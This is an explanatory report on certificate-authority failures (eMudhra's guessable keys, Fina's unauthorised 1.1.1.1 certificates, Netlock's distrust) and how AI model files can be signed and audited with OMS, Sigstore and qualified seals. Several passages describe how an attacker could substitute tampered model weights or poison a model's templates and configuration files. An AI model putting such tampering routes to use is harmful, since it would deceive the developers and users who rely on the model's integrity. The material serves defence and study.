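Time stamps can help rescue old signatures after a break-in, but they don't help here because a key that was guessable from the start was never safe. A time stamp can prove that a seal existed in June 2025, but anyone who had examined the public certificate closely could have worked out the key and made that seal.

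### The rehearsal

CAs create important keys in a key generation ceremony. Staff follow a written script in a secured room, with control split among several people so that none can act alone, and a hardware security module generates the keys. The ceremony is meant to leave evidence that the keys came from the right device and that nobody took a copy.

eMudhra's preliminary account, which Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes from Mozilla's public incident ticket, blames an approved departure from the usual script. The company planned to send the new keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, because some customers wanted them held there. It therefore rehearsed the transfer during the ceremony. Transferring a key means encrypting it, which engineers call wrapping, and decrypting it at the other end.

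The module first generated a proper set of keys. The script then wrapped, unwrapped and re-imported them, which left two objects with the same label for each CA. eMudhra later told Google that the certificates belonged to the re-imported objects, and that the participants had not understood that the two objects held different data. Staff sent the same weak keys to Sectigo for cross-signing. By 1 November eMudhra had still not explained why the unwrapping step produced numbers that fit in a single byte. It had first described the weak keys as newly created on the device, and later as re-imported copies.

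Hochstein observes that the customers' demand for local storage and the test were both safety measures, and that the steps they added introduced the flaw. Checking at the end that the public key in each certificate request matched the one the module had originally generated would have caught it.

### What auditors and certifiers had checked

eMudhra said the fault went undetected for 18 months and survived two independent audits, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. An earlier report gives an idea of what such audits cover. It concerns a ceremony for the company's root keys in 2024, and emSign publishes it. The auditor attests that the script contained appropriate procedures, that staff carried out all of them, and that they generated the keys in a physically secured environment.

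A ceremony can meet all of those conditions and still produce a weak key. An auditor who compares the staff's actions with the script will not notice an error in the script's code. The industry's baseline requirements for website certificates require an auditor to witness the creation of a root key or the CA to film it, but they only recommend this for intermediate keys that a CA makes for itself under its own root. eMudhra has promised the browser makers a full root-cause report, which should show whether an auditor saw the April 2025 ceremony and what the two later audits examined.

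A product certificate would not have helped either. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *eMudhra Certification Authority (emCA) v4.0.3* (2022) lists the company's certificate software as certified at EAL4+ until February 2027. That certificate covers the emCA software, but eMudhra attributes the fault to its ceremony scripts.

Supervision did catch a smaller problem in the meantime. According to a record on Mozilla's bug tracker, a Chrome review of eMudhra's filings in November 2025 found that the company had taken more than two months to register some other intermediates, created in 2024. The rule allowed seven days. By the time of the review, the eight weak keys had existed for half a year.

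The missing check was quick to run. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that within an hour of Wayne's report, Chrome's staff had run Google's key-testing tool over every CA certificate the browser trusts. They found no other weak keys of known types. The tools in common use at CAs had not tested for elliptic-curve keys that were too small. Chrome has since proposed that the database where CAs register their certificates require such a test. An issuer of seal certificates for AI developers could run one on each customer's public key before signing anything. The test would catch only known weaknesses. When Estonia began issuing the affected cards in 2014, nobody outside Infineon and its evaluators would have known to test for the chip's shortcut.

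### Whether anyone used the keys

The company said it knew of no evidence that anyone had recovered or exploited the keys before the disclosure, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026). It also said that seven of the eight intermediates never went into production and that the eighth had issued no certificates. Google partly supported this account, since the Certificate Transparency logs held no website certificates from the six intermediates that could issue them.

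This is strong evidence for users of Chrome, Firefox and Safari, which enforce the logs, but little evidence for users of software that ignores them, because an attacker targeting that software would have no reason to log a forged certificate. The logs also don't cover code signing. Helme concludes that the keys were open to anyone for about 17 months and that no one can know whether somebody noticed.

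After the disclosure, people tried the keys. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) reports a search for exploitation attempts in the traffic Cloudflare handles for many websites. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), a news service's summary of that post, gives that count for one week. Many of these attempts could have come from researchers and administrators testing their own systems.

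India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, said that the country's regulated digital signature certificates and its eSign service were unaffected. The Dutch government gave a similar assurance about its own certificates in 2011 and had to withdraw it within days. CERT-In's statement also came early, before eMudhra had explained the fault, but it is easier to check because anyone can detect a weak key of this type by testing its public half, whereas forged certificates at DigiNotar might have left no trace. The assurance could still be wrong about some other fault in the same scripts, and a special team from the IT ministry is investigating.

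On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business. Greig reports that its chairman put that business at 1 per cent of revenue and complained of "social media amplification". The company promised to keep its revocation services running until the last certificate had expired or been replaced. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more of its CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had stopped trusting the company. On 30 October eMudhra appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer. By 1 November it had not filed a formal incident report on Mozilla's ticket, and it argued that the rules gave it 14 days.

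About 30,800 genuine certificates under the same root belonged to one group of US customers, which had to switch to certificates from another eMudhra root. Most of the measurable harm so far has fallen on customers like these, whose certificates had nothing wrong with them.

### Why revocation stopped at the browser

Chrome had blocked the six website-issuing intermediates by 19:45 UTC on the day of the report, according to MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. Mozilla engineer Dennis Jackson wrote in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Firefox blocked them at 22:59, less than three hours after Mozilla received the report. Neither browser needed an update or a restart, because both regularly download a short list of blocked certificates in the background. eMudhra revoked its eight certificates on 18 October, and Sectigo revoked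 the cross-signed copies a day later.

By default, most other programs that make secure connections trust a list of roots stored on the disk and check neither revocation nor the transparency logs. Helme lists curl, Python, Node, Go, Java, git and package managers among them. The two companies' revocations had no effect on these programs, which stop trusting a bad intermediate only when someone changes the software or its list of roots.

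| Software | Response | What had to reach the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Firefox | Blocked on 17 October | A background blocklist |
| Safari, Mail and apps using Apple's own frameworks | Blocked from 19 October | Background configuration data |
| Windows | Blocked on 20 October | A background list, plus an update on 26 October for machines that cannot receive it |
| Go, Ubuntu | New versions | An update that someone has to install |
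| Command-line tools in macOS | No fix found by 2 November | A future macOS update |

The last row shows that the same Mac can both reject and accept a forged certificate. From 19 October, Safari rejected such a certificate, but the copies of git, curl and Python that Apple ships with macOS and its developer tools read a separate file of roots. If a chain ends at a root in that file, they ignore both Apple's block and the revocation. Apple said it would update the file but gave no date. The macOS version it released on 26 October did not fix the problem, and it restored the roots for anyone who had removed them by hand.

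Sectigo's cross-signature made the repair harder. Removing eMudhra's root from a list of trusted roots doesn't block the weak intermediates, because they also chain to a Sectigo root on which other websites depend. A program that can only add or remove whole roots must either cut off those sites or go on accepting the weak intermediates. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that many products have their own built-in lists and that most organisations have no inventory of them. eMudhra's intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a server that nobody updates could go on trusting them for more than 13 years.

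### What this means for downloading AI models

Tools of this kind also fetch AI models. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, keeps each model in a git repository and offers a Python library for downloads. A company's server may fetch several gigabytes of weights overnight, unattended and without a browser.

Suppose Example Labs publishes a model there, and a customer's server has an old list of roots. An attacker who could divert the server's traffic and had worked out one of the weak keys could pose as the site and supply an altered model. Comparing the file's hash with the one on the model's page might not reveal the change, because the attacker could also replace a hash sent over the same connection. According to a Mozilla engineer's account of the macOS problem, the same attacker could also intercept the passwords and access tokens that developers use to publish their own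 code, which would make it possible to alter the original files.

A seal on the model would help, because the customer could check it however the file arrived. But the check has to be better than the one that failed here. If the verifying program trusts a list of roots on disk and doesn't check for revocation, it will accept a forged seal from a revoked issuer. eIDAS requires validators of a qualified seal to confirm that the certificate was valid when the seal was made, so they cannot skip the revocation check. It does not require them to test whether the private key is guessable, so a seal made with the private key 4 would have passed until someone like Wayne reported it.

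## Fina and Netlock, 2025: what conformity assessment checks and misses

An auditor examined DigiNotar every year before the break-in, and eMudhra says two audits missed its weak keys. In the European Union, a provider must pass such an audit to become qualified, and courts presume that qualified seals are sound. Two cases from 2025 give an idea of how well the system works. Croatia's state-owned Financial Agency, known as Fina, issued website certificates for an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, under an internal rule that had stayed in place through years of audits. Google withdrew its Chrome browser's trust in Netlock, a Hungarian certificate authority (CA), and no supervisory body took part in the decision.

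### The audit cycle

The law calls the auditors conformity assessment bodies. Most are certification or inspection companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2162* (2025) sets common rules for them. Together with eIDAS itself, these rules produce the following cycle:

1. A national accreditation body examines the auditor and accredits it separately for each type of trust service.
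2. The provider hires an accredited auditor and pays for the audit.
3. The auditor reads the provider's documents, inspects its sites and tests samples of what it issues.
4. The auditor writes a report, which the provider must send to the supervisory body within three working days of receiving it.
5. For a new service, the supervisory body then grants or refuses qualified status.
6. The auditor carries out a surveillance assessment at least once a year and a full assessment at least every 24 months.

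The auditor compares the provider with standards from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The main ones are these:

| Standard | What it governs |
|---|---|
| EN 319 401 | All trust service providers: risk management, staff, security, incidents, closing down |
| EN 319 411-1 | Issuing certificates, from identity checks to revocation |
| EN 319 411-2 | Additional rules for qualified certificates |
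| EN 319 421 | Issuing time stamps |
| EN 319 403-1 | The auditors themselves |

An audit usually looks back over a year, but the visit is short. *Audit Attestation “VIG-25-093”, issued to “A-Trust GmbH”* (2026), from the Austrian auditor A-SIT, lists two audit dates, one on site and one remote, for the twelve months to 14 December 2025. TÜV NORD (2018) spent five days at Fina's offices in Zagreb to cover a year. Auditors can't check everything in that time, so they take samples. Under the 2025 rules, the report must explain how the auditor chose the samples and state how many person-days the work took. It must also include a "significant set" of tests or production samples, but the rules don't specify how many.

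The full report goes to the supervisory body, and the auditor publishes only a certificate of conformity. TAYLLORCOX (2026), an auditor in Prague, issued one on 2 March 2026 that lists the versions of six standards and is valid for two years. Anyone who wants to check that it is still valid has to phone the company.

Since the 2025 rules took effect, auditors may not issue a certificate of conformity if they find any failure to meet the legal requirements. Many findings are small. The Romanian CA certSIGN disclosed the findings from its 2025 audit, all of which the auditors had rated minor. One was that its practice statement, which describes how the CA works, did not explicitly match each certificate policy to its identifying number. Auditors who work from documents can easily find gaps like that.

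The provider chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing business. Several rules counter that pressure. The auditor can lose its accreditation, and the supervisory body may send an observer. It may also order an extra audit at any time, at the provider's expense. According to the text on EUR-Lex, if a provider misses the deadline for fixing a failure, the supervisory body considers the failure's extent, duration and consequences before deciding whether to withdraw the status of one service or the whole provider.

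### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, which millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Devices that encrypt their lookups first check the resolver's certificate. Someone with a certificate for 1.1.1.1 who intercepted a device's traffic to Cloudflare could therefore pose as the resolver, read the lookups and send back false addresses.

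Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). At least one named a fictional company, TEST D.D., as the holder. Fina's own count is 13, which its employee Miroslav Perincic reported in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, a public ticket on Mozilla's bug tracker. The extra one is probably a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address.

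Fina said that its staff had created the certificates to test the live system, had entered the addresses by mistake and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not confirm the destruction but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. "Mistake" understates the problem, because Fina issued twelve of these certificates in eighteen months. It revoked five of them within 33 minutes of issuing them, so somebody there was dealing with them at the time. Three were still valid when outsiders raised the alarm, and one of those was more than three months old.

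These were ordinary website certificates, not qualified ones. Microsoft's was the only major root store that included Fina by default, so software that relied on it would have accepted the certificates. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not include Fina.

### Why the audits missed the practice

Fina's practice statement had allowed internal test certificates since June 2019. Peter Cooper Jr., a commenter on the ticket, asked how that clause got into a document that also committed Fina to following the Baseline Requirements, the industry's rules for website certificates. Those rules forbid a CA to certify an address without checking who controls it. Perincic replied that the clause followed a section of EN 319 411-1 that provides for test certificates. An auditor who compared the clause with that standard could have found nothing wrong with it, because the problem was in how the staff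 used it.

Fina had a full external audit every year. Bureau Veritas did one in May 2020, eleven months after the clause came into force. Fina's web page *Legislation, Documents and Conformance Certificates* lists an audit attestation dated 23 June 2025. By then Fina had issued eight of the twelve certificates. The clause stayed in the practice statement until Fina published a new version in November 2025.

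Fina's staff also checked certificates themselves, on a sample, but they left test certificates out of it. Even a sample that included them could easily have missed the bad ones. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on internet security, put the number of unexpired certificates from the Fina authority involved at about 201. Suppose that an auditor picks 20 at random from 200 certificates, six of which are bad. The chance that all six escape is

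$\frac{180}{200} \times \frac{179}{199} \times \frac{178}{198} \times \frac{177}{197} \times \frac{176}{196} \times \frac{175}{195} \approx 0.53$

There were so few certificates that a program could have compared all of them, not just a sample, with the approved applications and flagged any that had no match. DigiNotar discovered its break-in through a routine comparison of that kind.

Fina also issued certificates without linting, which means running a program to check each certificate for errors before the CA signs it. The Baseline Requirements call for linting. Perincic explained that Fina's CA software could output a certificate for checking only after signing it, and that Fina had done no linting because it doubted this would satisfy the rule. By 12 December 2025 it had a linting process in place. Linting would probably have caught other faulty test certificates, which had invalid website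 names such as "test6". It would not have caught 1.1.1.1, because that address is correctly formatted.

### Why nobody noticed the log entries

Fina sent the certificates to the public Certificate Transparency logs, where Cloudflare could have found them. Cloudflare operates some of those logs and runs a monitoring service that warns its customers about such certificates. It missed these for three reasons:

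- Its monitoring did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses.
- It had too little filtering to cope with the huge number of certificates it requests for its own names.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Two people then reported the certificates through Cloudflare's channel for security researchers on 2 and 3 September 2025, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare's team started looking into the case only after a message to a public mailing list later on 3 September. By then, the first certificate had been in the logs for more than eighteen months.

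Cloudflare acknowledges that the discovery also depended on luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most DNS software does not, so Fina could have kept these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked for DNS. Perincic said on the ticket that 33 valid qualified certificates from Fina, which identify companies under the EU's payment services rules, are not in the logs. Outsiders can therefore search Fina's ordinary certificates for errors, but not those 33, which have a higher legal status.

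### What Microsoft and the Croatian supervisor did

Cloudflare engineer Bas Westerbaan confirmed in *Incident Report* (2025), the mailing-list thread about the certificates, that Cloudflare alerted Fina, Microsoft and the Croatian supervisory body on 3 September. Nine hours after the first notice, Microsoft told Cloudflare it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning.

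The supervisory body asked Fina for more information on 10 September. On 16 September it accepted the measures Fina had proposed and asked for a new conformity assessment as soon as possible, by an auditor that had never worked for Fina. As a public body, Fina had to run a tender, and the auditors it approached kept saying they were fully booked. Fina signed a contract with TAYLLORCOX in December, and the audit began on 15 December. The supervisory body received the report on 11 February 2026, almost five months after requesting the assessment. Fina still describes itself as a qualified trust service provider on the web page that lists the new audit.

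Meanwhile, volunteers and browser staff were questioning Fina on the Mozilla ticket, even though Firefox did not trust its certificates. They found more faulty certificates, including some for private network addresses, which no one can own on the public internet. They also got Fina to disclose the missing linting and the 33 unlogged certificates. But Fina took about two months to answer two questions from Mozilla's Ben Wilson about its testing procedures, and other participants complained about the delays.

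### Netlock and the root programmes

Browser and operating system makers decide which CAs their software trusts through root programmes. In Chrome's programme, Google considers whether a CA's value to users exceeds the risk of keeping it, so it can drop a CA without proving that the CA broke a law or that anyone was harmed.

Google applied that test to Netlock and Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom on 30 May 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. The announcement doesn't describe the incidents or identify which company was responsible for which failure, so readers have to look these up in public incident reports.

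Chrome rejected Netlock certificates issued from 1 August but continued to accept older ones. It goes by the date a transparency log put on the certificate's earliest receipt, because a CA could backdate the certificate itself. Website owners had two months' notice and could switch to another CA when their old certificates expired. Companies could also keep trusting Netlock on their own computers.

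Chrome's decision applied only to website certificates and did not affect Netlock's qualified status under eIDAS. Only the Hungarian supervisory body could withdraw that status, after giving Netlock a chance to fix the failure. A customer's qualified seal can therefore keep its full weight in court while Chrome shows a warning for a new website certificate from the same company.

That difference makes some sense, because the two judges answer different questions. A court may have to decide in 2032 whether a seal made in 2025 is genuine, and the sealing company's rights depend on the answer. Slow, formal proceedings suit that question. A browser has to decide in milliseconds whether to open a connection, and opening one wrongly can expose someone's password. In the Fina case, a supervisory body that could only set deadlines would have left users exposed in the first hours. Microsoft's block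 protected them but did not address Fina's procedures, which the new audit examined.

Root programmes have their own weaknesses. Google is a private company that judges CAs competing with its own. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google's CA accounted for 8.88 per cent of unexpired certificates and Microsoft's for 3.45 per cent. eIDAS gives a CA no right of appeal against a root programme. Programmes also reach different decisions about the same CA. Microsoft had accepted Fina when the other large programmes had not. A commenter on the Mozilla ticket asked how Microsoft had reviewed Fina's application, but got no answer there.

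### The dispute over Article 45

The 2024 amendments to eIDAS brought browsers into conflict with national supervisory bodies. Under Article 45, browsers must recognise qualified website certificates and display the identity data in them. The certificates may not be subject to mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. Member states decide, through their supervisory bodies, who may issue them.

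In November 2023, when the eIDAS text was nearly final, security researchers and browser makers tried to stop it. Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) argued that it moved the decision about whom to trust from browsers to governments. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that it would limit browsers' ability to enforce security requirements on certificates. Mozilla went further, saying in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023) that any member state's government could issue certificates for intercepting traffic and use them against every EU citizen. Attackers had already used this technique after a criminal break-in at DigiNotar, whereas Mozilla feared that governments would obtain the certificates by legal order. By 8 November, 504 scientists and researchers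 from 39 countries had signed the *Open Letter regarding the eIDAS Regulation* (2023), published by FIfF, a German computing association.

The Commission called the concerns a "misunderstanding" on 9 November and said there was no risk of government spying, according to Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a site run by the law's opponents. The site also notes that an industry group whose members sell qualified website certificates had lobbied for the article. Such lobbying is common and doesn't show that the law is dangerous, but it explains why the EU wanted browsers to display the certificates.

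The lawmakers gave a fuller answer in the preamble to the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), which leaves browsers free to secure connections with whatever technology they think best. On this reading, a browser must show who is behind a website but need not rely on the qualified certificate to encrypt traffic. This would remove most of the danger Mozilla described, because a forged certificate could show a false name without letting anyone read the traffic. However, a preamble can guide how judges interpret an article but cannot override it, and the ban on extra requirements is in the article.

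Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautions against identified certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificates' integrity. It must explain its reasons in writing to the Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate holder. If the supervisory body investigates and leaves the qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

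This would have worked reasonably well for the DigiNotar and eMudhra failures, where there was a specific breach or set of bad keys. Netlock is harder because Google had lost confidence in the company after a long series of failures, without pointing to a breach, and acted against certificates that had not yet been issued. If Google did the same to a company's qualified website certificates, the supervisory body could reply that nothing had happened to any identified certificate. The researchers' objection is strongest here, because browser makers put pressure on careless CAs by threatening to drop them before something serious goes wrong.

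The European Commission's detailed rules for these certificates apply from 6 January 2027, so browser makers and supervisors do not yet know how far the exception reaches in practice. The same conflict would arise if a law required a site like Hugging Face to accept every qualified seal on a model file. Someone would have to decide whether the site could reject a qualified issuer it considered careless.

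### Auditing an AI attester

Much of a conformity assessment would apply unchanged to a company that attests claims about AI systems, for example that a file is the model Example Labs released or that the model got a certain score in a test. The company would have to identify its customers, protect its keys, report breaches and plan for its own closure, and EN 319 401 already covers most of that. The cases so far suggest four additional tests.

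First, the auditor should compare every attestation, including those staff made for testing, with an approved request. Sampling makes sense when a human has to read each file, but a program can compare millions of records.

Second, the auditor should test the attester's keys with the tools that exposed eMudhra's, and not only check that the staff followed the script.

Third, it should redo some of the work. This is easy for a model file, because hashing the same file again must give the same result. Repeating an evaluation is harder. The auditor would need access to the model and the test questions, and scores usually vary a little from run to run, so a standard would have to set an acceptable difference.

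Fourth, the auditor should try to obtain a false attestation, for instance by submitting an altered file under Example Labs' name. The auditor should try internal routes as well as the one customers use. Testing only the customer route would have missed the problem at Fina, where the faulty certificates came from the staff's own test procedure.

Only the third and fourth tests concern whether the attester's statements are right, and current auditors have little preparation for them. The European Commission's rules require a team of at least two qualified people, knowledge of the relevant standards, and experience of three earlier assessments, which may all have been of ordinary information security systems. None of the standards on the Commission's list deals with AI. An auditor could therefore meet every requirement without knowing how someone might inflate a test score, for example by training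 the model on the questions.

The rules allow an auditor to subcontract testing to a laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for test laboratories. A specialist in AI evaluation with that accreditation could therefore repeat the tests while the auditor checked keys and records. The industry group behind Content Credentials instead runs its own conformance checks on products that sign media. Under either approach, someone must first define a correct AI attestation so that auditors have something to check against. Fina's test certificates show that this definition needs care, because the company could point to a clause in the standard that permitted them.

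The supply of auditors is also a problem. Fina needed about three months to find and hire one for an ordinary assessment, even though a supervisory body had asked it to hurry. An AI attester would need auditors who understand both trust services and model evaluation. Developers also now release new models within months of the previous ones, while eIDAS allows two years between full audits.

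## Signing model weights: the OpenSSF Model Signing format

The easiest attestation about AI to recheck is that a file is the model a developer released. Developers can already sign this claim in a shared format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes OMS as a way to cover all of a model's files with one signature without altering any of them.

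### One signature for many files

A downloaded model is a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, which developers often split into pieces because Hugging Face recommends chunks of about 20 gigabytes. Smaller files hold the configuration, which describes the model's structure; the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with; and often a template that formats the user's words before the model receives them.

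Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older ways of signing software work badly for such a folder. If the developer signs the folder as a single block, a small change to the configuration means processing every gigabyte again. If they sign each file separately, someone can combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every file will still pass verification.

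OMS signs a list instead:

1. The signing program hashes each file, or portions of very large files, several at a time.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest.
4. The program saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a reader needs to check them in a small separate file, known as a detached bundle.

To verify the model, the customer's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and checks that every hash matches the manifest.

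The toy hash and toy key from the first section are enough to show this. Suppose Example Labs releases three tiny files, and an attacker later changes the configuration from "SMALL" to "LARGE".

| File | Released contents | Hash in the manifest | Hash after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | MODEL | 49 | 49 |
| Tokenizer | WORDS | 79 | 79 |
| Configuration | SMALL | 57 | 43 |

Adding the three hashes gives 185 as the hash of the manifest. The toy key handles only numbers below 33, so the company keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 20, and signs that:

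$20^7 \bmod 33 = 26$

A customer checks the signature with the public key:

$26^3 \bmod 33 = 20$

After the attack, the manifest's signature is still valid, but verification fails because the configuration hashes to 43 and the manifest lists 57. If the attacker also wrote 43 into the manifest, the manifest's hash would be 171, which leaves a remainder of 6, and the signature would no longer be valid. Only someone with the private key could produce a valid signature for the changed manifest.

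Verification also fails if files are missing. When Red Hat signed a small IBM model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, the check reported a signature mismatch.

The small files can change how a model behaves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and similar files, and finds that signing only the weights does not stop it, but signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs does. Few publishers on open model sites sign the whole release, because they treat templates as code that people will edit.

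*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because a dishonest employee could alter it in between. It also advises customers to verify the model just before loading it, not only after downloading it. A signature made at the end of training cannot reveal earlier tampering. Google (2025) says that model signing protects users on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

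### Keys, certificates and accounts

OMS lets developers choose how to sign, and the simplest way is with their own key pair. Customers then need a trustworthy way to get the public key, because the bundle doesn't show who owns it. A thief who copies the private key can sign models in the developer's name until every customer hears about the theft.

A developer can also sign with a certificate from a public CA or the company's own CA. OMS accepts self-signed certificates too, but the name in them is only the signer's own claim.

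The third method is Sigstore, a public signing service for software that does away with long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. Signing with it takes five steps:

1. The signer logs in to an existing account with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which returns a token, a short-lived proof of the login. An automated training system can use an identity from its cloud platform.
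2. The signing program creates a new key pair.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public, append-only log, and the program puts proof of the entry into the bundle.

The log works on the same principle as Certificate Transparency. Each entry shows that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, so customers can check the signature years later. The log also makes it hard for a rogue employee to sign a model in the company's name unnoticed, if someone at the company reads it. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the signing tool, advises signers to watch the log for their own identity.

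Anyone with an account can make a valid Sigstore signature, so customers have to know which account to expect. The tool requires them to enter both the account and its login provider, with no default. If Example Labs signs as models@example.com, an impostor with a lookalike address can sign an altered copy of a model, and verification will pass for a customer who enters the impostor's address.

### Who signs and who checks

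NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its announcement *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs with its own certificate, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. The announcement's example is a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature on such a model traces the copy to NVIDIA, but customers rely on NVIDIA to have started from the original developer's genuine files.

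IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore. Customers check that the signature belongs to the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com and that IBM's login service confirmed the account. IBM calls signing an experimental feature and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

Nobody seems to have published a count of models with OMS signatures. The nearest figure is for signed commits, which are uploads that a contributor has signed with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent. The site has grown since then, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records. Even ten thousand signed models would be about a third of one per cent of those. That percentage would understate the benefit, because only 97,940 of the models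 had more than 100 downloads, and signatures on the popular ones would reach most users.

There are even fewer figures on how often people verify signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately and then run a command, steps that are easy to skip. It also has them fetch the certificate from NVIDIA's server with curl, one of the programs that kept trusting eMudhra's revoked intermediates. An attacker who could impersonate that server could supply an altered model with a matching signature and certificate. Customers can avoid this by getting the certificate once, through a channel they trust, and keeping it.

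Companies that run models on many servers have the same gap. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used system for running models this way. Each server usually downloads the model as it starts, and nothing checks what arrives. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing the data during the download to verify it added less than 0.1 per cent to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's downloader, but the project had not yet accepted the proposal when the paper appeared.

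*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested how AI assistants install software packages. The assistants opened signatures or similar evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified it in none, even when it was forged. The study covered packages, not models, and people may behave differently. Still, publishing signatures probably changes little unless the installing program verifies them automatically.

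OpenSSF describes a trial in which Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, signs a model when its owner uploads it, verifies the signature automatically and displays the result. Most users would then rely on the displayed result, although an intruder who controlled the site could presumably fake it. Users who want more assurance can still download the signature and check it themselves.

### A stolen login that did not expire

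Sigstore's use of short-lived certificates is meant to ensure that someone who steals a login token can sign only until the certificate expires. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that removed this limit. A thief with a single stolen token could have kept signing new files in the victim's name indefinitely.

The flaw arose because Sigstore accepted a kind of defective public key that gives no protection, and its handling of time stamps then let signatures made after the certificate had expired pass as if made in time. Chainguard says neither part was broken on its own, which is why tools that examine one program at a time miss such flaws. Chainguard found this one with an AI system that tests running software.

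Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released corrected versions of its Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The model-signing tool is built on the Python version, so people who verify models should update it. An older copy might still accept a forged signature if anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. Testing every public key before certifying it would have kept the defective key out, and would also have exposed eMudhra's keys.

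GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* (2026) reports a separate bug in Cosign, another Sigstore tool, which could under certain conditions accept a log entry that belonged to a different file. A forged signature could then pass without its own log entry, so the company watching the log for its name would not see the forgery.

### A qualified seal on the manifest

A Sigstore signature on a model identifies an account, and a customer who relies on it in court may have to prove who controlled that account. Example Labs could spare its customers that by putting a qualified seal on the same manifest:

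1. It obtains a qualified seal certificate from a qualified provider.
2. It hashes the model's files and produces the manifest, exactly as for OMS.
3. It seals the manifest with a key in a certified device. If the provider holds the key remotely, Example Labs needs to send only the hash of the manifest, never the weights.
4. It obtains a qualified time stamp that covers the manifest and the seal, preferably from a different provider.
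5. It publishes the sealed manifest and the time stamp beside the model and the ordinary OMS bundle.

A customer's program compares the files with the manifest, and validation software checks the seal against the EU's trusted lists. Keeping the seal in a separate file is less elegant than putting it inside the OMS bundle but much more likely to work, because European validation software is built for the signature formats of the standards body ETSI, and the OMS bundle uses a different one. In principle the developer could still make the seal inside the bundle, since the signing tool accepts certificates and keys held in hardware devices.

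With the seal, the certificate gives the company's registered name, and usually its registration number, instead of an email address. The court also presumes the manifest's origin, integrity and date. The evidence should last longer too. Customers can still check Sigstore signatures after their certificates expire, but doing so depends on a public log that no law requires anyone to maintain. A qualified provider must keep its records available even after it closes, and a qualified archiving service can preserve the sealed manifest for decades.

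Suppose that in 2032 a hospital sues over harm from a model it downloaded in 2027, and Example Labs denies that the hospital's copy is its model. With the seal, the hospital only has to show that its files match the hashes in the manifest, and the company must then disprove the origin. If the files do not match, Example Labs can produce the sealed manifest with its 2027 time stamp. This would help its defence but not settle the case, because the company could have sealed a second version the same day. The Sigstore log would make a hidden second release harder if the company had to log every release and customers refused any that was missing, but not otherwise, so there is a reason to use both systems.

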